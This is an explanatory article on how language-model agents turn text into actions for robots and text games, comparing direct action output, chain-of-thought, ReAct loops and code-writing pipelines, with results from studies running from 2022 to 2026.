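# Externally structured reasoning loops and chain-of-thought prompting in language-model agents

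## Four ways to get actions out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to an environment, such as a website, a game, or a kitchen with a robot in it, so that its outputs cause actions and the results come back as input. An *embodied task* requires an agent to move around or handle objects with a real or simulated body, such as by walking through a maze or putting a plate on a stove.

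Text doesn't translate easily into movement, and engineers have connected the two in several ways. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models control several robot bodies through different interfaces. They found that a model's score depended as much on the body and the interface as on the model itself.

### The agent loop

Every agent repeats one cycle. The environment yields an observation, such as a camera picture or a line of text. Code puts the observation into a prompt and calls the model, then reads an action out of the text the model returns and carries it out, which leads to a new observation. In the notation of *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the agent receives an observation $o_t$ at step $t$ and takes an action $a_t$ according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ contains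 everything the agent has seen and done so far. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the context. It can be a language model with its prompt or a few lines of Python.

Only one step of that cycle, the production of text, happens inside the model. The rest happens in the *harness*, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory, control flow and checks that turn a model into an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts. An observation interface turns raw signals into something the model can use, a context manager picks what goes into each prompt, and a store keeps plans, logs and files between calls. The control loop schedules the steps and determines when to stop or retry. The action interface turns the model's text into an executable operation, and a verification layer checks the outcome. Even the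 simplest agent has some version of most of these parts, if only a script that passes pictures to the model and its commands to the machine.

An agent acts in *open loop* when it carries out a plan without looking at the results, and in *closed loop* when it adjusts after each result. Berman and colleagues tested pure open-loop control on a course where the model gets a map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera, and must commit the robot's whole sequence of commands before the first step. Most agents look at something along the way, and how often they can look depends on how fast the model responds. In the same experiments, a call with one or two images usually took 5 to 15 seconds, and a call at a high reasoning setting took 15 to 60. Controlling a legged robot in real time would take about 83 commands a second, so Berman and colleagues froze the simulator while the model worked out each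 command. A robot arm on a fixed base can wait for the model, so they let the simulator run in that case.

### Torques, named actions and programs

Someone first has to decide how much of the movement the model will specify. At the lowest level, the model sets the torque, or turning force, of each motor. The four-legged robot in these tests has 12 joints to control, and the humanoid has 29. One level up, the model specifies how the hand should move, and a conventional controller works out the joint movements. At a higher level still, the model names an action such as "open fridge" from a fixed list. VirtualHome, the simulated household used to test plans in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), accepts 42 kinds of action.

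The language model can also delegate movement to a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network trained on robot data to map camera images and an instruction directly to robot motions. In *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call the VLA approach end-to-end and contrast it with hierarchical systems, which separate perception, planning and execution into modules.

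A *primitive* is a ready-made command that an agent can call. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing models that control robots by writing code, supplies two sets of primitives. The low-level set holds the tools a robotics programmer would use. `segment_sam3_text_prompt` finds the pixels that show an object named in words, `plan_grasp` proposes ways to grip it, `solve_ik` computes the joint angles that bring the hand to a chosen position, and `move_to_joints` moves the arm to those angles. The high-level set bundles such steps. One call to `sample_grasp_pose("plate")` returns a place to grip the plate, so the model doesn't have to deal with pixels, camera geometry or alternative grips. A human engineer did the bundling, so some of the skill in an agent's performance may come from its primitives. Fu and colleagues point to earlier systems with commands like `stack_objs_in_order()`,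 which leaves a model little to work out about stacking.

*Code as policy* means that the model writes a program that reads observations and calls primitives, and the program controls the body. People have run robots on hand-written programs for decades. Liang and Zeng (2022), in *Robots That Write Their Own Code*, say these programs typically detect objects, sequence motor commands and adjust to feedback. They point out that programming each new task takes time and an expert. A language model trained on millions of lines of code might write the program instead. A program also avoids the speed problem, because it can react at the computer's pace without waiting for a model call. In one of the interfaces Berman and colleagues tested, the model writes a Python function, `controller(obs)`, that turns each observation into an action.

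### One plate, four arrangements

"Put the plate on the stove" is one of the kitchen tasks that Berman and colleagues adapted from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm has seven joints and a fixed base. In this example, the plate is on a counter and the stove is within reach.

In *direct action generation* the model outputs each action or motor command, with no program in between. It gets the instruction, pictures of the scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but it has to judge the plate's position from the pictures because it isn't given coordinates. It returns seven numbers, three to shift the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper, which might mean "two centimetres forward, five down, no turn, stay open". The arm makes that small move, and the harness calls the model again with new pictures and readings. A full attempt can run to hundreds of commands,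 and one bad grip can spoil it. The model can also work at a higher level, returning "take plate 1" instead of the numbers.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* gets a model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before its answer or action. The prompt contains the same task, a list of permitted actions, and perhaps a worked example in which reasoning comes before the answer. The model might first write that the plate is on the counter, the gripper is empty, and a pan occupies the front burner, so the plate should go on the back one. It then lists the actions: go to the counter, take the plate, go to the stove, put the plate on the back burner. The harness executes the actions and ignores the reasoning. If it executes the whole list without sending anything back to the model, the agent acts in open loop, and if the plate slips at the second action, the agent continues through the remaining actions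 without it. Yao and colleagues criticize chain-of-thought in general on similar grounds, because the model reasons from its own internal representations and nothing from outside corrects it.

A *reasoning model* needs no such prompt, because its developers have trained it to produce long internal reasoning before it answers. Berman and colleagues could set the amount of reasoning, for example to a budget of 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Reasoning models make it harder to tell direct action generation apart from reasoning, because the same request for seven numbers may get only the numbers from one model and pages of reasoning followed by the numbers from another.

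In a *ReAct loop* the model alternates written thoughts, actions and observations in one growing text. Yao and colleagues add the space of language $\mathcal{L}$ to the set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$, so that the agent chooses from $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. A thought is an output from $\mathcal{L}$. It doesn't change the environment or return an observation, but it becomes part of the context for the next call. In the plate task, with commands in the style of ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the model might first write that plates tend to be on counters or in cabinets, then issue "go to countertop 1". The harness runs the command and adds the game's reply to the text, in this case a list of objects that doesn't include a plate. The context for the next call includes the failed search, and the model may write that the cabinet is worth a try.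 Once it has the plate, it can note that only the stove remains. In household games, where an attempt takes many actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought.

An *external pipeline* is ordinary code outside the model that fixes which question the model gets next and what happens to each answer. For the plate, the pipeline's first prompt contains the instruction and a description of the scene, and asks for a plan in words. The model returns three lines: find the plate and the stove, grip the plate, set it down on the stove. The second prompt contains those lines and the documentation of the primitives, and asks for a program. The answer could look like this, on the pattern of the cube-stacking programs that Fu and colleagues print:

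```python
grip_pos, grip_turn = sample_grasp_pose("plate")
stove_pos, _, stove_size = get_object_pose("stove", return_bbox_extent=True)

open_gripper()
goto_pose(grip_pos, grip_turn, z_approach=0.1)   # come in from 10 cm above
close_gripper()

target = stove_pos + np.array([0, 0, stove_size[2] / 2 + 0.02])
goto_pose(target, grip_turn, z_approach=0.1)
open_gripper()
```

The pipeline runs the program without calling the model while the arm moves. Then the *verifier*, a part of the harness, checks whether a step or task succeeded. It may be a line of code that compares the plate's position with the stove's, or a second model. Fu and colleagues use a vision-language model that compares pictures from before and after, and records what changed and whether the task is complete.

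This program has a bug that a verifier could catch. A gripper usually holds a plate by the rim, and the program moves the gripper to the middle of the stove, so the plate may hang off one side. The pipeline puts the program, its printed output, any error messages and the verifier's report into a third prompt and asks for a repair. The model returns a version that shifts the target by the distance between the plate's centre and the grip. If nobody resets the kitchen during a trial, as in Fu and colleagues' tests, the new program also has to pick up the plate from wherever it now lies. When a program succeeds, the pipeline can save it in a *skill library*, a store of working programs that the agent can call again when the next order concerns a frying pan.

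### Who organises the reasoning, and what comes out

The ReAct loop and the pipeline differ in where the reasoning is organised. In the ReAct loop the model's own text settles what to consider next, and in the pipeline code that someone wrote beforehand settles it. They also differ in the form of the output, which is a single action in one and a whole program in the other. It is easy to credit one difference with the work of the other, but any combination is possible:

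| | The model returns an action | The model returns a program |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text organises the reasoning | A ReAct loop in which each command is one like "take plate 1" | A coding agent that chooses for itself when to plan, write, test or rewrite the plate program |
| Outside code organises the reasoning | A script that always asks where the plate is, then what is in the way, then for one action | The pipeline that asks for a plan, then a program, then a repair |

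Yao and colleagues compare ReAct with acting alone by deleting the thoughts from the ReAct examples to make "act-only" prompts. The commands stay the same, so only the reasoning varies. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) focuses on the form of the output, contrasting programs that spell out control logic, branches and feedback loops with the choice of a skill from a predefined list. Berman and colleagues also sort by output. Their model may issue low-level commands one at a time, write a Python controller, give orders to a pretrained policy, or train its own policy by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). An experiment that compares a program-writing pipeline with a ReAct loop that uses named actions changes both the organiser and the output, and often the primitives and the feedback too. If the pipeline does better, it is unclear which change was responsible.

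A real system can fit more than one category in the table. The agent that Fu and colleagues built works in rounds with a fixed structure. In each round, the harness collects nine candidate programs, has a model merge them into one, runs the result and reports what changed. But each candidate also counts as a vote on whether to finish or write another program, so the models partly determine how many rounds there are. On one of the physical robots, the programs can also pause to ask a vision-language model a question, such as which of several outlined objects to pick up, and branch on the answer. In that case, a model wrote the code that organises the reasoning.

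### From 2022 to 2023

The arrangements appeared within about eighteen months. In January 2022 Huang and colleagues asked language models to turn household chores into lists of named actions. Wei and colleagues described chain-of-thought prompting the same year, for questions in arithmetic, common sense and symbolic reasoning, with no environment involved. In SayCan, published by Ahn and colleagues in April, a language model proposed next actions for a robot and a separate model ranked them based on what the robot could see. In July Huang and a largely different group published Inner Monologue, which fed reports from the environment back into the prompt.

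A robotics group at Google released *Code as Policies* in September 2022, and ReAct came out in October. Like *Code as Policies*, ProgPrompt, by Singh and colleagues, had models write robot plans as programs. It appeared at a robotics conference in 2023. In May of that year, Wang and colleagues presented Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft that writes programs, checks them and keeps the successful ones in a skill library. RT-2 followed in July. Its developers trained a vision-language model further on robot data so that it outputs the robot's movements as tokens instead of writing programs. The survey by Liang and colleagues traces the idea of the vision-language-action model (VLA) to RT-2.

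## Asking the model for actions directly

In direct action generation, the model has to handle every part of control in its next output. To put the plate on the stove, it has to track the situation, such as whether the gripper still holds the plate. It has to choose an action that the environment accepts and the situation permits, because an arm can't set down a plate it hasn't picked up. If it controls the hand itself, it also has to judge distances well enough to close the fingers on the rim. It also has to answer before the scene changes. Giving the model a list of named actions removes most of the need to judge distances, and using an arm that can stand still while the model computes removes most of the time pressure.

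### Plans that read well and didn't run

In 2022, Huang and colleagues encountered the problem that a language model may propose actions its environment does not permit. They gave models the name of a household chore, such as "make breakfast", with one worked example, and asked for the steps. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete the chore, and the VirtualHome simulator tested whether it would run. Plans from the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, were approved in 78% of judgements, compared with 70% for plans written by people. The people had to use the simulator's restricted vocabulary, which may have lowered their approval rate. Only 8% of GPT-3's plans ran in the simulator.

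Many of the failures were small. A model might write "open TV" where the simulator only accepts "switch on TV", or take milk from a closed fridge. Some smaller models produced more plans that ran, but mostly by copying the example and ignoring the chore.

The repair put ordinary code between the model and the simulator. The code first searches a set of solved chores for the one most similar to the new chore and puts its plan in the prompt as the example. The model then proposes several phrasings of the next step. A second language model converts each phrasing, and each of the 47,522 steps that VirtualHome accepts, into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The code gives every accepted step $a$ the score

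$$\max_{\hat a}\,\big[\,C(f(\hat a), f(a)) + \beta\, P(\hat a)\,\big]$$

where $\hat a$ is one of the model's phrasings, $f$ produces the vectors, $C$ measures their similarity, $P$ is the average log probability that the model assigned to the phrasing, and $\beta$ is a weight. The highest-scoring step goes into the plan and also into the prompt, so the model continues from a step that the simulator understands. If no step scores above a threshold, the plan ends there.

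With this procedure, the share of GPT-3's plans that ran rose from 8% to 73%. For Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on code, it rose from 18% to 79%. Mapping steps to the accepted list mattered most, since Codex reached only 31% without it. Codex reached 55% when the code translated the plan only after the model had finished writing it. However, the judges' approval of the plans fell from 78% to 66% for GPT-3 and from 65% to 55% for Codex. Some phrases, such as brushing teeth with both toothbrush and toothpaste, had no good single counterpart on the list, and the procedure ended some plans too early.

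The repair makes every step a valid VirtualHome command, but a step may still be impossible when the agent reaches it. The model plans without observations of the room, so its plan can't account for a fridge that is already open. Huang and colleagues also assume that a separate controller can carry out commands like "grab cup". Their results therefore provide little evidence about geometry or speed.

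### Keeping track of position

An agent that receives observations still has to combine them into a picture of where it is. *LangSuit·E* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests this without images, so that vision errors can't interfere. Its agents move through rooms described in text and are told only what is in view, such as a red ball on the right. In the low-level setting, the agent moves one step ahead or turns by 90 degrees. The high-level setting offers commands such as `goto`, which takes the agent to any location it can currently see.

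When GPT-3.5 output actions without writing any reasoning, it did much better with high-level actions than with low-level ones on two kinds of task. On instructions like "put the red ball next to the box on your left", its success rate rose from 13% to 77%, and the average number of steps fell from 28 to 7. On household chores, success rose from 9% to 23%. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the gain came from the commands. On tasks where the agent has to rearrange a room's objects into a target layout, success was 8% with low-level actions and 5% with high-level ones, which suggests that walking was not the main obstacle there.

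Jia and colleagues also had the model summarise its position and progress before each action, in addition to writing ReAct-style thoughts. With low-level actions, this raised accuracy on questions about whether a room contains some object from 9% to 48%, but success on household chores fell from 14% to 10%. With high-level actions, the summary helped with chores but hurt on those questions. Each figure is based on 50 to 100 tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, a written summary did not reliably replace a command that removed the need to track position and progress.

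### From motor torques to a pretrained gait

Berman and colleagues added cameras, gravity and motors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published their study in July 2026. It covers twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and several generations of Claude. They used one prompt template for each interface and didn't tune it for individual models. Most settings had 35 attempts per model, and the main robot-arm test had 200.

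The simplest bodies were a pendulum to balance, a hopping machine, and TwinFlipper, a new game in which the player keeps a ball in the air with pinball flippers. Every model did poorly at TwinFlipper when choosing the forces itself. Writing a Python controller generally worked better than training a policy by reinforcement learning, which also requires the model to set up an environment and a reward. TwinFlipper was an exception, because GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy for it. Newer Claude models were usually no better than older ones on their first attempt, but improved much more when they could retry.

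Without extended reasoning, models return about 0.2 to 0.4 actions a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow to control a legged robot in real time. The simulator is paused for these machines and the legged robots while the model responds, so the scores show what a model could do if it answered instantly.

Even so, models often did badly when they set the motors directly. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote strong Python controllers for balancing the four-legged robot, but fell far behind when they set its motors themselves. The simulator waited for their answers, so slow responses can't explain the gap. With direct control, the model has to coordinate twelve joints at every step, and a small error can topple the robot if the next command doesn't correct it, whereas a controller applies the same correction rule each time. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced by direct control but couldn't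 make it stand up. No model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position by any method.

The robot arm is a fairer test of direct control because it can wait for the model while the simulator runs. Across 40 LIBERO tasks, models completed the whole task in 0 to 5.5% of attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models got further before failing, and reached and grasped the right object more often. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but completed fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and adjustments.

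Berman and colleagues also gave models a pretrained walking policy for the four-legged robot. The model only had to set forward, sideways and turning speeds, while the policy moved the legs. On eleven navigation tasks, the best model scored 54 out of 100. The main difficulty became knowing where the robot was. No model could steer a real robot once around a loop of office hallways. Some walked past the opening to the next corridor. Others wrote that they had turned into it when they hadn't, then turned again and went the wrong way.

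Models also seemed to make little use of older turns. In the robot-arm tests, Berman and colleagues deleted most of the interaction history, keeping the first ten turns and the most recent six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse. A longer record evidently didn't help the models keep track of the situation.

### Measuring a distance instead of judging it

Berman and colleagues also tried giving the robot arm's model depth maps, which show how far away each point is, and overlays that outline and label each object. Neither reliably helped, though both contain information a model needs to pick up an object.

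Performance did improve when the model could move a cursor, a small red X, over the image from the gripper's camera and query which object lay under it and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 attempts), and every other model also improved considerably. The cursor gives the model the distance to a chosen point as a number, so the model doesn't have to estimate it from the image. Similarly, a compass that gave the walking robot's heading in degrees improved results in every configuration.

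A purely visual aid can mislead a model, as happened once with the real four-legged robot. Berman and colleagues drew a crosshair at the centre of the camera picture. Opus 4.6 noted that a small bin was to the left of the crosshair, concluded that the way was clear, and walked the robot into the bin. The robot caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

With the cursor, the model still output every movement itself, but the harness did part of the perception. Much of the model's apparent weakness at acting was therefore a weakness at measuring. The cursor also had to be made by hand, and the arm still failed most of the time, with a success rate of 32%.

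### Sharing control with a trained robot policy

VLAs also output movements directly, and do it well on tasks close to their training data. According to *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), how far a VLA generalises depends on the range and variety of the robot recordings used to train it. Developers usually have to train a VLA further for each new task. A VLA that learned by imitation can also struggle to recover from mistakes, because a mistake can put the robot in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover.

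Berman and colleagues paired their language models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each arm movement. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal. On the 40 standard tasks, every language model scored far higher with MolmoAct than when controlling the arm directly, but every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse in this setup than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

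On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete at all, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 succeeded on some attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded on a substantial share. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted proposals at about the same rate as on the familiar tasks, even though the proposals were now bad. The sample was small, at 36 attempts per model, but the results suggest that a supervising language model helps the VLA on unfamiliar tasks and hinders it on familiar ones.

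### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two months after the Anthropic study. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the model's skill at 3D modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm with paintbrushes, and after five iterations it painted a striking picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

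More systematic tests followed in October and November. Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, ran six models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks such as putting two groceries in a basket. At each turn the model received two camera pictures and the robot's own readings, but no object positions. It replied with a target position and orientation for the hand, and a harness moved the hand there in a straight line. Each of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning setting had 100 attempts, and these are the scores at the highest setting:

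| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% |
| Gemini-4 Argon | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% |

Some of these scores are far above the 5.5% that Berman and colleagues recorded, but the two tests used different tasks as well as different models, and the prompt that Espinola and colleagues wrote includes eight rules of good handling, such as lifting an object a few centimetres to confirm the grip. Scores did differ widely between models under one harness, which shows that the model matters a great deal. The type of task mattered too. Over all 18 combinations, models put cream cheese and butter in a basket in 58% of attempts, but never put two mugs on the correct plates, or a mug on a plate with a pudding to its right.

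Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, examined GPT-6 Astra on twelve sets of robot tasks. The model output numbers such as hand positions or joint angles, with no examples and no training for the tasks. It also had to state the purpose of each action, which let a second copy of the model judge whether the action had worked. Six of the twelve sets show how widely the results vary:

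| Task set | What it involves | Attempts | Tasks completed | Failed actions later put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | LIBERO tasks with altered scenes | 64 | 98% | 100% |
| Meta-World+ | Short arm tasks, about 12 actions each | 50 | 98% | 98% |
| OpenViTac | Tight-fitting parts, using vision only | 130 | 80% | 66% |
| UniVTAC | Tight-fitting parts, using vision only | 80 | 76% | 17% |
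| RoboDojo | 42 tasks that test precision, memory, long sequences and generalisation | 2,100 | 22% | 57% |
| StationeryBench | Desk tasks on a real two-armed robot | 100 | 7% | 32% |

About half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action that the model later corrected, which is a clear advantage of acting in closed loop. Correction takes time, though. On LIBERO-MAX, where attempts averaged about 100 actions, the model corrected only 18% of its failed actions within the next ten actions, but all of them by the end. In Espinola and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 49 calls, and a limit of 900 control steps could cut an attempt short. That may explain some of the gap between 98% and 44% on two sets of related tasks.

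Du and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra far outperformed a VLA on their tasks, but the VLA had not had the extra training on those tasks that it would normally need. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* offers a comparison that is fairer to trained policies. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra received a description based on one recorded example per task and competed with policies trained on robot data. It came first on short tasks, with 73.2%, and completed a new combined instruction that both trained policies in the comparison failed. In November, language models ranked first and second in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of all systems designed specifically for robots.

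Named actions don't always beat direct control, either. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes tests on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells datasets for AI. GPT-6 Astra, acting directly from camera pictures, picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, against 30% for a conventional control system. When the model instead chose from predefined motions based on text descriptions, it managed 25% on an easier test. Because the tests differed, the size of the gap between the two approaches is uncertain. GPT-3.5 had gained a lot from `goto` because walking was its main difficulty and text was its only source of information. In Toloka's test, text replaced pictures that the model could use well.

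### What "direct" still leaves to other software

The strong results of autumn 2026 depend on what the model's output numbers represent. *Embo-Harness* (2026) compares several ways for a frontier model to specify the same kind of work. When the model set the joints itself, it succeeded in 20% of attempts without examples, and when it wrote several frames of motion at once, it succeeded in 40%. *Embo-Harness* treats both figures as substantial drops, and concludes that the model's skill comes more from seeing where things are and naming where the hand should go than from knowing how robots move.

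In Espinola and colleagues' test, the `move_to` command divided the path into about eleven small steps, roughly half a second of motion, and a conventional controller worked out how the joints should move. The command is a primitive, though it does much less than "grasp plate". It also lets the model respond more slowly, because the model only has to answer once per movement of the hand.

On average, the hand covered only 64% to 72% of the distance the model requested, so a model that assumed its commands had worked would soon have been wrong about where the hand was. Models sometimes lost track of the task too, and in 287 of the 1,800 attempts they declared it finished when it wasn't. Du and colleagues saw a related error in GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes kept trying to lift or carry an object it had already dropped. Such actions made up 9.5% of its grasping failures.

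Small errors of position remain the largest problem. In Du and colleagues' analysis, three in five grasping failures happened as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too high or too far to one side. The model had generally found the right object. It recovered from 64% of failed grasps but only 36% of alignment failures, and extra attempts barely helped with alignment. These shares mostly reflect RoboDojo, where more than four-fifths of the failed actions occurred. They also depend on GPT-6 Astra's labels for its own actions, which initially matched human annotators' labels in about 80% of a sample of 400 actions. Agreement rose above 90% after the annotators reviewed the disagreements and accepted many of the model's labels.

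Other tests gave similar results. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) reports in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Models still had this difficulty when given five human demonstrations before each trial. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), which tested this, GPT-6 Astra stacked cups in 8 of 10 trials but closed a lid in only 2 of 10, and Claude Fable 5 never closed the lid. Precision may be improving quickly, though. Playground measured no progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold.

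Speed has improved less. Huxiu describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra directly control a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second. It lasted five seconds because the model couldn't keep up. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a newer test of the humanoid on which every model failed in July. It lets each model practise five times per task and keep the notes and code it wrote, so it doesn't isolate direct control.

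Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, lists the reasons researchers had doubted that language models could fully control robots: slow responses, poor spatial sense and a weak grasp of physics. Isola thinks all these limits are starting to fade and expects that the remaining ones can be overcome. But Isola still lists delay between commands as a current problem, along with reliability, which matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. Direct control by the strongest models is also expensive. An attempt cost about $5 in Toloka's tests, and $7 to $8 with the two best models in Espinola and colleagues' test, where more than half of the attempts failed.

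## Step-by-step reasoning inside the model

Some failures in direct control happen because the model loses track of the task. GPT-6 Astra sometimes tried to carry objects it had already dropped, and other models declared tasks finished too early. Written reasoning might help. If the model writes that "the plate is in the gripper and only the stove remains", the next call can start from that note instead of working out the situation again from a long list of commands and replies.

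### What a thought adds, and what nobody checks

Yao and colleagues included four kinds of thought in the example games in their ALFWorld prompts. Some break the goal into steps, some record which steps are done, and some name the next step. Others recall where household objects usually are, so that an agent looking for a desk lamp starts with desks, shelves and dressers. A game can have more than 50 locations, so a good first guess saves many moves. A model may have learned where objects usually are in training but not use that knowledge when it has to produce the next command straight away.

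A thought adds no new information about the room. In ALFWorld, the harness replies "OK." to every thought, true or false. If the plate has slipped and the model writes that the gripper holds it, that false sentence stays in the context for every later call. A later observation may contradict it, but nothing forces the model to give the observation more weight than its own earlier text.

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The model answered either from memory with chain-of-thought prompting or in a ReAct loop that could search Wikipedia. The team then read 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of the ReAct failures. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of the ReAct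 failures, compared with 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. In the ReAct loop, the model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

Chain-of-thought answered 29.4% of questions correctly and ReAct 27.4%. Combining them gave the best result, 35.1%. The agent started with ReAct, and if it had no answer after seven steps, a fixed rule switched it to chain-of-thought, where it sampled many answers and took the most common one.

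### ReAct in the household game

ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it away, which can take an expert more than 50 steps. For each type, Yao and colleagues added thoughts to three recorded solutions and built six prompts, each with two of the three. They tested PaLM on 134 games that were not among the examples, using these prompts and matching act-only prompts.

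PaLM completed 71% of the games with the best ReAct prompt, 48% with the worst, and 57% on average. With the best act-only prompt, which left out the thoughts, it completed 45%. An earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert solutions for each task type completed 37%. With GPT-3, ReAct reached 78%.

The gain from adding thoughts varied by task. In the heating tasks the best score rose from 74% to 96%, while in the simplest tasks it rose from 88% to 92%. When the agent had to find and place two objects, the best score was 41% with or without thoughts. Without thoughts, PaLM often failed to split the goal into steps or lost track of the state of the room. In one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

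Yao and colleagues also tested whether the kind of thought matters. They replaced the free thoughts with ones that only restate the situation and what remains to be done, in the style of Inner Monologue. The best prompt of this kind had a 53% success rate. The model was often wrong about when a step was finished or where an object was likely to be, which suggests that the free thoughts helped largely by breaking down the goal and recalling common sense.

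*Reflexion* (2023) extends the idea from single steps to whole attempts. When a ReAct agent fails a game, the model writes down what went wrong, and the harness includes this note in the prompt for the next attempt. ALFWorld only signals whether a task is complete, so the harness must detect attempts that are going badly, either by asking a language model or by using a hand-written rule that detects hallucination and inefficient planning. With the rule, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games over 12 rounds of attempts. ReAct with retries but no notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds, and its hallucination rate settled at 22%. The 130 games aren't comparable with the 71% above, which allowed one attempt per game. The gain also depends on the hand-written rule, which is outside the model and determines when it reflects.

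### Replacing the thoughts with placebos

The comparison with act-only prompts shows that PaLM did better with thoughts in its examples, but it doesn't show why. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, separated three possible explanations: thoughts help because they alternate with actions, the content of the thoughts guides the model, or the examples in the prompt resemble the task so closely that the model can largely copy them.

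They kept the game and the ReAct code, and changed only the example solutions in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Instruct played all 134 games. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were more expensive, so they played 60, ten of each type.

To test the effect of alternating thoughts with actions, Verma and colleagues moved all the thoughts in an example before the first action, which makes the prompt resemble chain-of-thought prompting. Because the agent can't know in advance where an object is, they changed wording like "Now I find an apple" to "Once I find an apple". A second version also replaced the names with "the object" and "the desired location".

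To test the content of the thoughts, they replaced each one with the placebo "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", or reversed the order of the sentences within each thought. In another version, the example contains two actions that fail, with the game's reply "Nothing happens". The failure example they print has no thoughts. The last version adds thoughts that explain these failures.

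To test the third explanation, they either swapped object names for synonyms, changed the goal and added pointless repeated moves, or showed only the shortest solution. They also took examples from other task types. The table shows the percentage of games each model completed.

| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
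| All thoughts at the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Thoughts at the front, names removed | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Sentences in thoughts reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Different goal, repeated moves | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
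| Shortest solution only | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| Six examples, one per task type | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of two examples from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better with the thoughts at the front, which counts against alternation as the source of the gain. The evidence on content is mixed. GPT-4 won 22 of 60 games with placebo thoughts and 14 with real ones, a difference that could plausibly come from chance. Claude Opus got worse under every change to the position or content of the thoughts. Most of its drops were small, but placebo thoughts cut its wins from 34 games to 18. The content of the thoughts therefore seemed to matter most for Claude, which also did best with standard ReAct, and Verma and colleagues' conclusion that content matters little fits the GPT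 models better.

The choice of examples caused the largest drops. When both examples came from another task type, no model completed more than 7% of the games. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models mimic similar solutions in the prompt instead of reasoning about the task. But the models may also have failed because the prompt doesn't list the commands, so they had to learn the wording of each command from the examples. The games about heating food came with examples about putting an object somewhere, which never show the heating command.

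The result of another test is harder to explain this way. GPT-3.5 Instruct was given examples of placing one object and then had to place two, which requires the same commands twice. Its success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

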